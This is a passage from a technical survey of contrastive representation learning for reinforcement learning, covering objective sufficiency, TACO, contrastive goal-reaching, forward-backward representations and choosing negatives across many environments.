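To test whether an encoder could serve other tasks, Stooke and colleagues trained one on data from four DMControl tasks, using only 20,000 updates, and froze it. Agents using it matched or beat end-to-end agents on four tasks outside its training data. Three of these tasks had robots or objects absent from that data (a hopper, a pendulum and a finger), and the fourth was cartpole with sparse reward. On Atari, an encoder trained on eight games did worse than single-game encoders on three of them, and doubling its width made up part of the difference. When the researchers trained an encoder on seven games and tested it on the eighth, most scores fell, though they stayed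 well above those of a frozen random encoder.

The features transferred to the DMControl test tasks, but a new policy was trained for each task on that task's reward. The experiment therefore measures how quickly an agent learns with features from other tasks, not zero-shot generalisation. No training pair linked a state in one task with a state in another.

The same paper reports that most of its pretrained encoders picked the right positive from hundreds of candidates more than 90% of the time, but this accuracy did not predict how well the agent would perform. An encoder can evidently solve the matching problem with only part of the state. In Breakout, one encoder told moments apart mainly by the position of the paddle, and the agent using it performed poorly. Adding random shifts and drawing negatives from nearby moments in the same trajectory shifted the encoder's focus to the area near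 the ball.

### What three objectives are bound to keep

Rakelly and colleagues asked which parts of the state an objective forces the encoder to keep, assuming training succeeds completely. They applied their stricter standard, $Q^*$-sufficiency, to a set of reward functions. An encoder meets this standard if, whenever it merges two states, every action has the same optimal value in both under each reward function in the set.

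The condition has to cover every action because the value of a state, $V^*$, is the value of the best action and does not identify that action. Similarly, *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves that an embedding of goals can predict values perfectly and still fail to determine the action. For example, two goals at equal distances to an agent's left and right have the same value but require opposite moves.

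Rakelly and colleagues compared three quantities that an encoder might maximise, writing $Z$ for the embedding and $A$ for the action:

$$J_{\text{fwd}} = I(Z_{t+1};\,Z_t,A_t), \qquad J_{\text{state}} = I(Z_{t+k};\,Z_t), \qquad J_{\text{inv}} = I(A_t;\,Z_{t+k}\,|\,Z_t).$$

Forward information measures how well the current embedding and action predict the next embedding. State-only information, which CPC and ATC maximise, leaves out the action. Inverse information measures how well two embeddings predict the action taken between them.

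Forward information is sufficient for every reward function that depends on the state. An encoder that keeps the whole state maximizes forward information, so the embedding from any other encoder that maximizes it must, when combined with the action, carry as much information about the next state as the whole state does. Later rewards depend on the current state and action only through the next state. An embedding that lost information about the future return would therefore also lose information about the next state, and its encoder would not reach the maximum. Two states with the same embedding therefore have the same distribution of returns after each action, and so the same action values.

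Forward information allows two states to be merged only if each action leads to the same next-state distribution from both. State-only information requires the distributions to match only after averaging over the data-gathering policy's actions, and this averaging can hide a difference that the agent needs.

### A merger that costs the objective nothing

The four-state example shows the effect of the averaging. The agent moves from $s_0$ or $s_3$ to $s_1$ or $s_2$, and then back to $s_0$ or $s_3$. Only $s_2$ gives a reward. One of the two actions leads to $s_2$ from $s_0$, and the other leads to $s_2$ from $s_3$. The data come from a policy that picks each action half the time.

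The agent spends a quarter of its time in each of the four states. If the encoder distinguishes all four, the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Given the current state, there are two equally likely next states, which leaves 1 bit of entropy. The state-only information is therefore $2 - 1 = 1$ bit.

Merging $s_0$ and $s_3$ leaves three possible values for the next embedding, with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The next embedding is now certain from $s_1$ or $s_2$, but still has two equally likely values from the merged state, so 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain on average. The state-only information is therefore $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ bit, the same as before, because the merger reduces the entropy and the remaining uncertainty by the same amount.

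Forward information does fall when the two states are merged. With four separate states, the current state and action completely determine the next state, which gives 2 bits. In the merged state, knowing the action no longer helps predict the next state, because the same action leads to $s_2$ from one of the two original states and to $s_1$ from the other. The information falls to $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ bit. An agent that plans on the merged embedding reaches the reward half as often, so its return halves.

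Inverse information fails for a different reason. In another small MDP, taking the same action in two states leads to different places, and the agent has to take opposite actions in them to reach the reward. An encoder can merge the two states and still recover every action from the embeddings before and after it. The objective therefore stays at its maximum while the return again halves. Requiring the embedding to also predict the immediate reward does not help if both states give the same reward.

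### The same failures in images

Rakelly and colleagues then looked for these failures in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They collected 50,000 transitions with random actions, trained an encoder on each objective, froze it, and ran SAC on the embeddings with five seeds.

In the basic game, the inverse encoder did worst. The agent does not control the fruit, so an encoder can identify every action without recording where the fruit is. A network trained to predict the fruit's position from this embedding made large errors. Using data from an optimal policy did not solve the problem.

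To test state-only information, Rakelly and colleagues added a gripper that has to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so under random actions its present state doesn't predict its later one. A network trained to predict the gripper's state from the state-only embedding did about as well as chance. An agent using that embedding learned to move under the fruit but opened or closed the gripper at random. The forward encoder worked in both games and did at least as well as an encoder trained by reward alone. The gap between sufficient and insufficient objectives grew when the game's background contained ten coloured circles, redrawn at random at each step.

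ATC may have done so well without actions because its data came largely from agents that were learning or had learned their tasks. If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the state already determines the action, and Rakelly and colleagues note that state-only information is then sufficient. Data from trained or learning agents is closer to that case than data from random play. ATC's developers also fed actions to the predictor in preliminary tests and saw no strong immediate improvement.

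Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) give a broader condition in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, which studies learning from video without action labels. They prove that temporal contrast recovers the underlying states if the data cover every reachable state and each pair of states differs by some margin in what tends to follow. Such a margin exists, for instance, when a third state can be reached from only one of the two, as is common in navigation. The merged states in the four-state example have no such margin.

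The guarantee also assumes that nothing in the image moves predictably on its own. Misra and colleagues superimposed ten coloured diamonds on a grid world and two shooting games. When the diamonds followed a fixed path through each episode, the agents using temporal contrast failed completely, probably because the encoder could match observations by the diamonds and ignore the game. Predicting the future image worked better, since knowing the agent's state helps to predict much of that image. With a contrastive loss, the encoder can match observations using a single reliable clue, and in data from many levels that clue can be a fixed wall layout.

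More video would not reveal what the agent controls if the actions are missing. Misra and colleagues describe a screen filled with identical mazes, of which the agent controls one. Without actions, the data doesn't identify the agent's maze, so the encoder has to memorise all of them, and the number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of mazes.

### Putting actions into the loss

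The remedy that follows from the analysis is to give the encoder's predictor the actions. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TACO*, did so for robot control from pixels. They maximise

$$I\big(Z_{t+K};\,[Z_t,U_t,\dots,U_{t+K-1}]\big),$$

where each $U$ is a learned embedding of an action and $K$ is 1 or 3. The anchor is thus an observation together with everything the agent does until the positive. This also gives the loss a steadier target. In ATC, how often one observation follows another changes whenever the policy changes. Once the full action sequence is part of the anchor, that probability depends on the environment alone, though the mix of negatives still shifts with the policy. (A score that includes an action can also say how good that action is for reaching a chosen future, which is the idea behind contrastive goal-reaching.)

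Zheng and colleagues state a theorem that extends the forward result to any $K$: at the maximum, state-action pairs with equal embeddings have equal optimal values. The theorem needs a qualification for $K$ above 1. Suppose a coin flip puts the agent in one of two rooms, where going left is rewarded in the first and going right in the second, and both exits lead to the same corridor. The room has no effect on anything three steps later and can't be predicted three steps earlier, so an encoder could merge the two rooms and keep the objective at its maximum. TACO's full loss fixes this in practice, because it also trains the embeddings to predict the total reward over the $K$ steps. The full loss includes CURL's loss as well, and weights all three parts equally.

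TACO is built on DrQ-v2. Its average score on nine hard DMControl tasks after a million steps was 560, compared with 401 for DrQ-v2 alone, a reported gain of 40%. Nearly a third of that gain comes from one task, finger-turn-hard, where the score rose from 220 to 632. TACO also beat Dreamer-v3 and another model-based agent on six of the nine tasks.

Zheng and colleagues also compared temporal losses on the same base agent, giving each a learned action embedding. DRIML, an earlier method, uses only the first action of the sequence in its loss, so it differs from TACO only when $K$ is above 1.

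| Task | DrQ-v2 | ATC (no actions in loss) | DRIML (first action) | TACO (all actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped run | 407 | 432 | – | 541 |
| Walker run | 517 | 502 | – | 637 |
| Hopper hop | 192 | 112 | 216 | 261 |
| Reacher hard | 572 | 863 | 835 | 883 |
| Acrobot swingup | 210 | 206 | 222 | 241 |

TACO scores highest on every task, as the theory would suggest, but the size of its lead varies a good deal. On reacher-hard, ATC's loss, which doesn't use actions, gives nearly all the improvement, and on walker-run ATC's standard deviation is 171. The DrQ-v2 score for acrobot is also doubtful, since the paper's main results give it as 128.

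The best time gap between anchor and positive, $K$, depended on how fast the picture changed. On hopper-hop, Zheng and colleagues varied how many simulator steps each action lasted. The best $K$ was 5 with one step per action, 3 with two, and 1 with four. These gaps equal 5, 6 and 4 simulator steps, so the best gap stayed about the same in simulator time. TACO's main computational burden is its batch size of 1,024, with which it processes 35 frames a second, compared with 130 for DrQ-v2.

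Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use an objective of this kind in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*. They train an embedding of the state and action to be close to the embedding of the next state and to have high mutual information with it. They prove that closeness alone does not guarantee high mutual information. Their agent matched or beat strong rivals across 73 control tasks, though they also changed how it samples its past experience.

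Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, replaced image reconstruction in Dreamer with a contrastive loss that matches the state and a sequence of actions to patches of the later image. On three DMControl tasks, the change made little difference against plain backgrounds, but it did far better than reconstruction on all three when natural video played behind the robot. Li's model learned from actions and rewards, while the encoder in the diamond experiments was trained without either, which may explain why the two results look opposite. Li used three seeds per task, and the results don't show which part of the method made the difference.

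### Why sufficiency stops at the training environment

Rakelly and colleagues' positive result assumes that the data-gathering policy tries every action and reaches every state, and that the encoder receives the full state and exactly maximizes its objective. It also assumes that reward depends on the state alone, because forward information can miss reward that comes directly from an action without affecting what happens next. These ideal conditions strengthen the negative results, since an objective that fails under them has no guarantee under worse ones. But no finite training run fully meets the conditions, so the positive result is weaker in practice.

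An unseen environment violates the coverage condition. A state that never occurs in the training data doesn't affect the objective, so the objective can reach its maximum whatever that state's embedding is. Two new states that need opposite actions may well get the same embedding.

Even on the training states, an encoder can be sufficient without making any useful mergers, as long as it avoids harmful ones. An encoder that gave each state its own random code would be sufficient, yet nothing the agent learned in one state would help it in another.

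Adding more levels to the data does not change this, and maximising forward information can even stop an encoder from merging states that it needs to treat alike to generalise. For example, two ledges in different levels may call for the same jump. What the agent sees after the jump reveals which level it is in, so an encoder that merged the ledges would lose information about the next observation and fall short of the maximum. Knowing the level exactly does not guarantee good control either. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) proves that an embedding can identify the current environment as well as the data allow and still fail to preserve the optimal action values.

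## Contrastive goal-reaching, which matches states to the futures they lead to

In the methods described so far, the contrastive loss helps an agent that learns its values separately, from reward. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used the contrastive score itself as the value function. In goal-conditioned RL, the agent must reach a given goal state $g$, and its policy $\pi(a|s,g)$ chooses an action $a$ based on both the current state $s$ and the goal. Nobody has to design a reward, because any state in the agent's experience can serve as a goal.

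### Values as chances of arriving

For the analysis, Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward for a goal as the probability of being there at the next step, multiplied by a constant:

$$r_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(s_{t+1}=g\,|\,s,a).$$

Adding up the discounted rewards gives the value of an action:

$$Q^\pi_g(s,a) = \sum_{k\ge 1} w_k\,p^\pi(s_{t+k}=g\,|\,s,a), \qquad w_k = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}.$$

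The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, so this value is a probability (or a probability density, if states are continuous). It is the chance of finding the agent at $g$ after a geometrically distributed delay $k$. The values for all possible $g$ form the discounted future-state distribution, $p^\pi(g|s,a)$, which many papers call the occupancy or successor measure. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the average delay is 100 steps, and half of all delays are 69 steps or shorter.

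Positives are therefore easy to sample. The algorithm takes a state and action from the replay buffer, draws a delay, and looks up the state that the same trajectory had reached by then. Future states of other state-action pairs serve as negatives. One encoder, $\phi$, embeds the state and action, another, $\psi$, embeds the goal, and the score is their inner product:

$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g).$$

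ATC, by contrast, used a fixed delay and left out the action.

### Why the best score ranks actions

The main version of the method replaces InfoNCE with a yes-or-no question about each pair: is $g$ a real future of $(s,a)$, or a random one? With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(f(s,a,g^+)) + \log(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^-)))\big].$$

Real and random pairs carry equal weight, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a pair is real is $p(g|s,a)/(p(g|s,a)+p(g))$. Setting this equal to $\sigma(f)$ gives

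$$e^{f^*(s,a,g)} = \frac{p^\pi(g|s,a)}{p(g)} = \frac{Q^\pi_g(s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

When the agent compares actions for one goal, $p(g)$ is the same for all of them, so the action with the highest score also has the highest value. The policy network learns to choose actions with high scores.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. If it arrives at step $k$, the sum is $\gamma^{k-1}$. Going left gets it there in 3 steps and going right in 10, so the sum is 0.81 for left and 0.39 for right. If the goal makes up 30% of all sampled futures, the best scores are $\ln(0.81/0.3) = 0.99$ for left and $\ln(0.39/0.3) = 0.26$ for right. A rarer goal would raise both scores by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

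InfoNCE can rank actions incorrectly here because its best score includes an arbitrary function of the anchor, which now contains the action. Subtracting 1 from every score for "left" would leave the loss unchanged, but left would then score −0.01, below right. One remedy is to make the goal the anchor and have the classifier find the matching state-action pair. The arbitrary term then depends only on the goal and can't change the order of the actions. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this "backward" loss with the score $-\|\phi(s,a)-\psi(g)\|$, so the agent chooses the action whose embedding is nearest to the goal's.

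### What counts as alike

Under this objective, two state-action pairs are alike to the extent that the policy that collected the data reaches similar future states from both. The loss does not use reward. Two goals are alike when the agent tends to reach them from the same states by the same actions.

The data-gathering policy affects how close the embeddings are, even when the environment stays the same. For example, two rooms might be joined by an open door, with one action leading into the first room and another into the second. If the policy moves freely through the door, the futures that follow the two actions soon overlap and the embeddings are close together. If it never uses the door, the futures have nothing in common and the embeddings are far apart.

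With finitely many states and any policy that depends only on the current state, two state-action pairs with identical future-state distributions must also have identical next-state distributions. But the next state has a weight of only $1-\gamma$ in the future-state distribution, or 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$. A network trained on limited data may well miss a difference that small, so in practice which pairs it treats as alike depends largely on what the policy does later. As with other temporal losses, the network can also identify the positive example by its wall layout, which stays fixed within an episode. This is why the objective fails on Sokoban puzzles with many layouts.

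Because the score depends on the policy, it can also mislead the agent. In the example above, suppose that nine times out of ten the policy turned back after going left and never arrived. The value of going left falls from 0.81 to 0.08, and the score now favours the longer route. Replay buffers usually mix data from many policies, and *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) defines the future-state distribution over such a mixture. The score therefore estimates how often this past behaviour reaches $g$, including when the agent was heading somewhere else.

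Collecting new data with the improved policy and training again should correct such errors over time. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that each round approximately improves the policy, assuming finitely many states and actions and a perfectly learned score. The proof also requires the algorithm to discard a training example if its trajectory was much more or less likely under the goal the agent was pursuing than under the one it reached. If this test has tolerance $\epsilon$, a round can still lower the value by up to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is $198\epsilon$, and since values here cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.005. Discarding examples sometimes hurt performance, so the main experiments skipped this step and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

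### The 2022 experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms and mazes, with five seeds per task. They compared it mainly with HER, which relabels past experience with goals the agent actually reached and then trains an ordinary actor and critic. When the agents observed the simulator's state, only contrastive RL solved the hardest task, moving an object from one bin to another, and it also did best on two pushing tasks. On an ant-maze task where the goal was just a position, a model that predicted the future-state distribution directly did better than contrastive RL.

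With image observations, contrastive RL used no augmentation or additional loss, yet it beat HER even when HER used DrQ's augmentation, an image-reconstruction loss or CURL's loss. On these goal-reaching tasks, changing the RL algorithm helped more than adding a representation loss to the old one. Contrastive RL was also faster, processing 105 image batches a second compared with DrQ's 28. In a separate puck-pushing test, its success rate fell from 75% to about 35% when the camera moved with the robot's hand, so the puck was hidden at the start.

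The last experiment trained agents on fixed datasets of an ant robot walking through mazes, with no further interaction. Eysenbach and colleagues added an imitation term to keep the policy close to the data. They compared this version of contrastive RL with IQL, a strong method that learns values by temporal differences, updating each estimate using the estimate for the next state. Contrastive RL did better in five of six mazes, by 9.0 and 6.6 points in the two large ones and by about 1.5 in the two medium ones. In the simplest maze it was 7.7 points behind. IQL did not use goal relabelling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

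### Very deep networks

RL agents that take the simulator's state as input usually have networks of two to five layers, and adding more has seldom helped. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that adding layers does help in contrastive RL. They used shortcut connections and normalisation to keep deep networks trainable, and measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal.

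| Task | Steps near goal, 4 layers | Steps near goal, 64 layers | Training hours, 4 layers | Training hours, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm push, easy | 308 | 762 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 | 11.7 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 5.1 | 24.0 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 12.5 | 50.3 |

The largest gain the paper reports, 1,051-fold, is so high because the small network in the last row almost never reached the goal. The absolute gains are still large. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. On the plain humanoid task, for example, the agent threw itself at the goal with 4 layers and walked upright with 16. In one humanoid maze, scores kept rising up to 1,024 layers. Extra depth helped SAC and HER-based agents little or not at all.

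Depth also changed which states the agent treated as close to its goal. In a maze where the ant must first walk away from the goal to reach it, the 4-layer network gave high values to places near the goal in a straight line, even when a wall stood between them. The 64-layer network's values reflected distance along the corridors. Both networks were trained on the same objective, which defines likeness the same way, but the shallow one learned a cruder approximation of it.

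A deep network also explores better and so gathers better data. To separate the effect of exploration from that of representation, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow learner on data from a third agent. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when that agent was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. The benefit therefore requires both data that contain the futures and a network that can represent them. With fixed datasets, extra depth mostly did not help, and performance dropped sharply between 4 and 64 layers in two of three environments.

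### From nearby goals to distant ones

Since distant goals are hard to reach by chance, it would help if an agent that had practised on nearby goals could reach distant ones too. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, related this ability to an invariance. Let $w$ be a waypoint on the best route from $s$ to $g$. A policy is invariant to planning if

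$$\pi(a|s,g) = \pi(a|s,w).$$

For the purpose of choosing the next action, such a policy treats the distant goal and the waypoint as alike.

They proved that this can extend success from nearby goals to all goals. The policy must choose actions by a quasimetric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the two directions. Suppose it acts optimally for every goal closer than $c$. A goal up to $2c$ away has a waypoint within $c$, and the policy takes the same action for both. It therefore acts optimally for goals up to $2c$ away, and by the same argument up to $4c$, $8c$ and so on. The proof requires success on nearby goals from every state, so it covers new pairings of familiar states but not unfamiliar states.

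Real policies lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles, and Myers and colleagues call the fraction they keep $\eta$. On a simple navigation task, $\eta$ was about 0.5 for contrastive critics that used ordinary distance between embeddings and about 0.8 for CMD-1, a contrastive method with a quasimetric network. If a policy always reached goals 10 metres away, an $\eta$ of 0.8 would give 51% success at 80 metres, and an $\eta$ of 0.5 would give 12.5%. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated ant on goals within 10 metres. Some methods generalised further than others, but none generalised perfectly.

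Deeper networks help here as well. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated ant in a U-shaped maze with starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it at distances of up to 6 units. With four layers, the ant could reach only the easiest test goal, but with 64 it sometimes reached the hardest.

Stitching means joining pieces of different trajectories. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) distinguishes exact stitching, where two trajectories share a waypoint, from generalised stitching, where their waypoints differ and the agent has to recognise that two different states would work equally well as the join. Contrastive RL draws its positives from within one trajectory, so any stitching must come from how the network generalises. *MSPR* (2026) reports results for an ant maze whose training trajectories are too short to reach the test goals. Contrastive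 RL succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 93% for HIQL, an agent that first picks a subgoal and then acts to reach it. But temporal differences alone did not solve the problem, since a goal-reaching version of IQL succeeded only 34% of the time.

Raising $\gamma$ makes the delays longer to cover more distant goals, but *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) found that values up to 0.999 did not close the gap with a method that plans through waypoints on long tasks. Nakamura and colleagues had a similar result on a task where a robot hand turns a valve. This is probably because a very high $\gamma$ gives near and distant states similar weights, so the score hardly distinguishes a quick route from a slow one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 100 steps ahead gets 40% of the weight of one 10 steps ahead, but with $\gamma = 0.999$ it gets 91%.

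Nakamura and colleagues' own method, ViSA, deals with a related problem, that states which are hard to reach seldom appear as positives. For each positive $v$, it draws a second state $u$ from later in the same episode, usually near the end. Using these states as ordinary extra positives would distort the estimated chances of arrival. ViSA instead relies on the identity

$$I(s,a;\,v) = I(s,a;\,v,u) - I(s,a;\,u\,|\,v),$$

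which brings the later state into the estimate and then subtracts what it adds beyond $v$. When Nakamura and colleagues left out the subtraction, or drew $u$ from unrelated episodes, the agent did worse than plain contrastive RL. On a real robot hand that turned a valve to a chosen angle, ViSA succeeded about 60% of the time, roughly 1.5 times the rate of plain contrastive RL. The agents had practised in simulation first.

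### Transitions that need the same actions

A robot moves its legs the same way when it walks backwards in two different corners of a maze, but it ends up in different places, so contrastive RL is unlikely to treat the two cases as alike. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (Daval, Peri and colleagues, 2026) changes what the loss matches to capture this similarity in movement. In its method, CARL, the anchor is a pair of states $k$ steps apart, and the positive is the sequence of actions that led from one to the other. Two pairs are alike when similar action sequences connect their states, wherever they occur.

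The researchers first tested CARL in five identical grid rooms that differed only in their coordinates. They trained the encoder on data from all five rooms but the policy in just one. HIQL with CARL's embedding solved the task in the other four rooms, while plain HIQL failed there. With 4 training rooms out of 20, HIQL solved 12 unseen rooms with CARL and 8 without it. On OGBench, a set of goal-reaching tasks with fixed datasets, adding CARL improved HIQL on 20 of 22 tasks. It raised success on a task of arranging objects on a table from 38% to 70.5%, but made no clear difference in one ant maze with random teleports.

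CARL's objective keeps only what helps to identify the actions, so it resembles the inverse information that Rakelly and colleagues showed to be insufficient. This probably does less damage in CARL because the policy that carries out the skill also receives the current state directly. Daval and colleagues note that the method needs data from a fairly competent policy, and that sparse data can make it merge pairs that should stay separate. The best $k$ varies with the environment.

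Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, kept the future state as the positive but put a sequence of $H$ actions into the anchor, so the score becomes $f(s,a_{1:H},g)$. The policy also outputs $H$ actions at once. With $H = 3$, average success rose by 93.1% across 11 online tasks and by 31.7% across 18 offline robot-arm datasets. Nearly all of the offline gain came from datasets with noisy actions. On puzzle tasks, for example, success rose from 9% to 34% with noisy data but went from 29% to 28% with clean data.

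Korniak and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra information in a sequence of actions. A sequence reveals at least as much about where the agent is going as its first action does, and a single noisy action may reveal very little. On one noisy dataset, knowing a single action raised the score's accuracy at picking out the true future from a batch by about 4.5 percentage points over knowing the state alone, and knowing 30 actions raised it by about 9.5. To test whether the gain came only from committing to several actions, they trained a single-action critic to imitate the three-action one. A policy based on this critic still did about 30% to 100% better than standard contrastive RL on three datasets.

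More information did not always produce a better policy. On the same noisy dataset, success peaked at about 72% with a five-action critic and fell to nearly zero with a 30-action critic, even though the 30-action critic's scores were the most accurate. When Korniak and colleagues transferred what the 30-action critic had learned to a five-action critic, success recovered to about 50%. The 30-action critic evidently contained useful information that the policy network could not extract. Online, the gains also depended on carrying out each sequence in full; an agent that replanned at every step did worse than standard contrastive RL.

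As in TACO, the longer anchor also makes similarity depend less on the data-collection policy, which now affects only what happens after the first three steps. *PRTS* (2026) instead applies contrastive RL to general robot models.

### One representation for every reward

So far the agent has had a goal state to reach, but the future-state distribution can in principle serve any reward that depends on the state. Up to a constant factor, the value of an action under the data-gathering policy is the average reward over its future states. Suppose an encoder could write the ratio $p(g|s,a)/p(g)$ as an inner product $F(s,a)^\top B(g)$. Then for any reward $r$,

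$$Q_r(s,a) = F(s,a)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{p(g)}\big[B(g)\,r(g)\big].$$

The agent could learn $F$ and $B$ once, without any reward, and adapt to a new task by computing a single average.

These are values for the policy that gathered the data, which may be poor. Forward-backward (FB) learning aims for the optimal policy instead. Both the policy and $F$ depend on $z$, and the policy chooses the action that maximises $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If training succeeded completely, the agent could compute $z_r$ for any reward and immediately behave optimally. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, give two reasons to doubt that training can succeed completely.

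The first concerns the size of the embedding. FB predicts future state-action pairs, and with $n$ such pairs the future distributions form an $n \times n$ matrix that always has rank $n$. The product of two embeddings of $d$ numbers has rank at most $d$, so an exact representation needs $d \ge n$. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions would need 400 numbers, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With a smaller $d$, the error in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. $z_r$ consists of $d$ averages, so when $d < n$ some nonzero reward makes all of them zero. The agent then predicts a value of zero for every action and has no basis for choosing. The true values are not all zero, and they grow as the reward grows, so the error does too.

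The argument proves that such rewards exist, but perhaps nobody would want to use them. It also does not carry over directly to the contrastive score, because there the inner product equals the logarithm of the ratio, and taking exponentials can turn a low-rank matrix into a full-rank one. But the value of a new reward is then an average of $e^{f(s,a,g)}\,r(g)$ over all states, so the agent can no longer summarise the reward in one short vector.

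The second reason is that FB's training may not converge. FB's policy depends on $F$, and the target $F$ is trained to match depends on the policy. Zheng and colleagues proved that the resulting update is not a contraction, a step that always brings two estimates closer together. The standard proof of convergence therefore does not apply, though FB might still converge. In a test with three states and three actions, its representation still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps, and its value predictions violated a condition that true optimal values satisfy.

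The alternative, one-step FB, learns $F$ and $B$ for the fixed data-gathering policy, then improves on that policy once for each reward. In the same small test, its errors against its own, easier target fell below one in a million. Without further training on the new reward, it beat FB on eight of ten sets of control tasks, and it raised the average score on tasks with a four-legged robot from 246 to 645. One step of improvement may not be enough when the best behaviour differs greatly from the data. On a task of moving a single cube to a goal, one-step FB scored 3, while HILP, which learns a distance to goals, scored 30.

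## Choosing negatives when the data mix many environments

Contrastive goal-reaching methods take their negatives from other trajectories. If all the trajectories come from one maze, a negative differs from the positive mainly in where things are, so the encoder has to learn how the agent moves through the maze. But if each trajectory comes from a different maze, the encoder can tell positives from negatives by the walls alone, without learning how the agent moves. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* and proposed a remedy, CRTR, that changes only how the training pairs are sampled.

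### Embeddings that cluster by maze

Their main example is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The training data were 100,000 trajectories on 12-by-12 boards with four boxes, and the walls differed between trajectories. An encoder trained with ordinary temporal contrast learned almost immediately to pick the right positive nearly 100% of the time. But when Ziarko and colleagues plotted its embeddings in two dimensions, each trajectory formed a tight, isolated cluster. The first and last positions of a game had almost the same embedding, so distances between embeddings were of little use for judging progress.

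Batch size helps explain this. Picking the right candidate out of 512 takes 9 bits of information, and knowing which of 100,000 mazes a state belongs to can provide up to 16.6 bits. Once the encoder has recorded the walls, the loss is close to zero and almost no gradient remains for learning about the boxes.

Ziarko and colleagues measured the damage by computing the rank correlation between the embedding distance from a state to the end of its trajectory and the actual number of steps. The ordinary encoder had a low correlation, even though it solved the matching problem almost perfectly. Across 96 short training runs on each of three puzzles, runs with a higher rank correlation tended to have a higher success rate (correlation 0.80 to 0.90).

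Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, had found the same failure in a simpler setting, 17-frame videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. The encoder ignored the noise and recorded the dot when the noise changed in every frame, but failed to record the dot when the noise stayed fixed within each video and differed between videos. They also described a solution that minimises the loss without using the dot, in which the encoder copies part of the background and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The predictor in these experiments received the dot's actions, so including actions in the loss does not prevent this failure, although it prevents the harmful merger in the four-state example.

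### Negatives from the same context

Ziarko and colleagues split each state $s_t = (c, u_t)$ into a fixed context $c$ and a part $u_t$ that changes, as in a contextual MDP. In Sokoban, $c$ is the layout of walls and target squares, and $u_t$ is the positions of the player and the boxes.

Their idealised method first picks a context. It then draws an anchor $x$ and a positive $x_+$ from a trajectory with that context, and draws all the negatives from the same context too:

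$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x_+,x_-|c}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x,x_+)}}{e^{f(x,x_+)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}e^{f(x,x_-^k)}}\right].$$

Minimising this loss raises a lower bound on $I(X_+;X\,|\,C)$, the information that the anchor gives about the positive when the context is already known. The chain rule splits the information that anchor and context jointly give about the positive in two ways:

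$$I(X_+;X,C) = I(X_+;X) + I(X_+;C\,|\,X) = I(X_+;C) + I(X_+;X\,|\,C).$$

Ziarko and colleagues assume that $X_+$ is independent of $C$ given $X$, which means that the context adds nothing to what the present state already reveals about later ones. Sokoban meets this assumption because every state shows the walls. The term $I(X_+;C\,|\,X)$ is then zero, which leaves

$$I(X_+;X\,|\,C) = I(X_+;X) - I(X_+;C).$$

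Suppose there are 1,024 equally common mazes, and that within a maze the current state gives 3 bits of information about a later state. Ordinary temporal contrast can draw on 13 bits, 10 of which come from recognising the maze. When the negatives come from the same maze, only the other 3 bits help.

The best scores change in the same way. The best score is $\log\,[p(x_+|x)/p(x_+)]$ with ordinary negatives and $\log\,[p(x_+|x)/p(x_+|c)]$ with negatives from the same context, both up to a constant for each anchor. If there are $M$ equally common mazes, the first score exceeds the second by $\log M$ for every pair of states in the same maze, however far apart they are. For states in different mazes, the first score is minus infinity, which explains the isolated clusters.

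If all the negatives share a feature with the anchor, that feature cannot help identify the positive. Encoding it therefore does not lower the contrastive loss, and the encoder tends to drop it. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) compares choosing negatives to choosing augmentations in image learning. CURL makes an encoder ignore crop position by varying it between the anchor and the positive. The designer can get a similar effect for walls by choosing negatives that have the same walls as the anchor.

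The idealised loss never compares states from different mazes, so if corresponding states in two mazes end up with representations that are close together, that is because of how the network generalises.

### Several pairs from each trajectory

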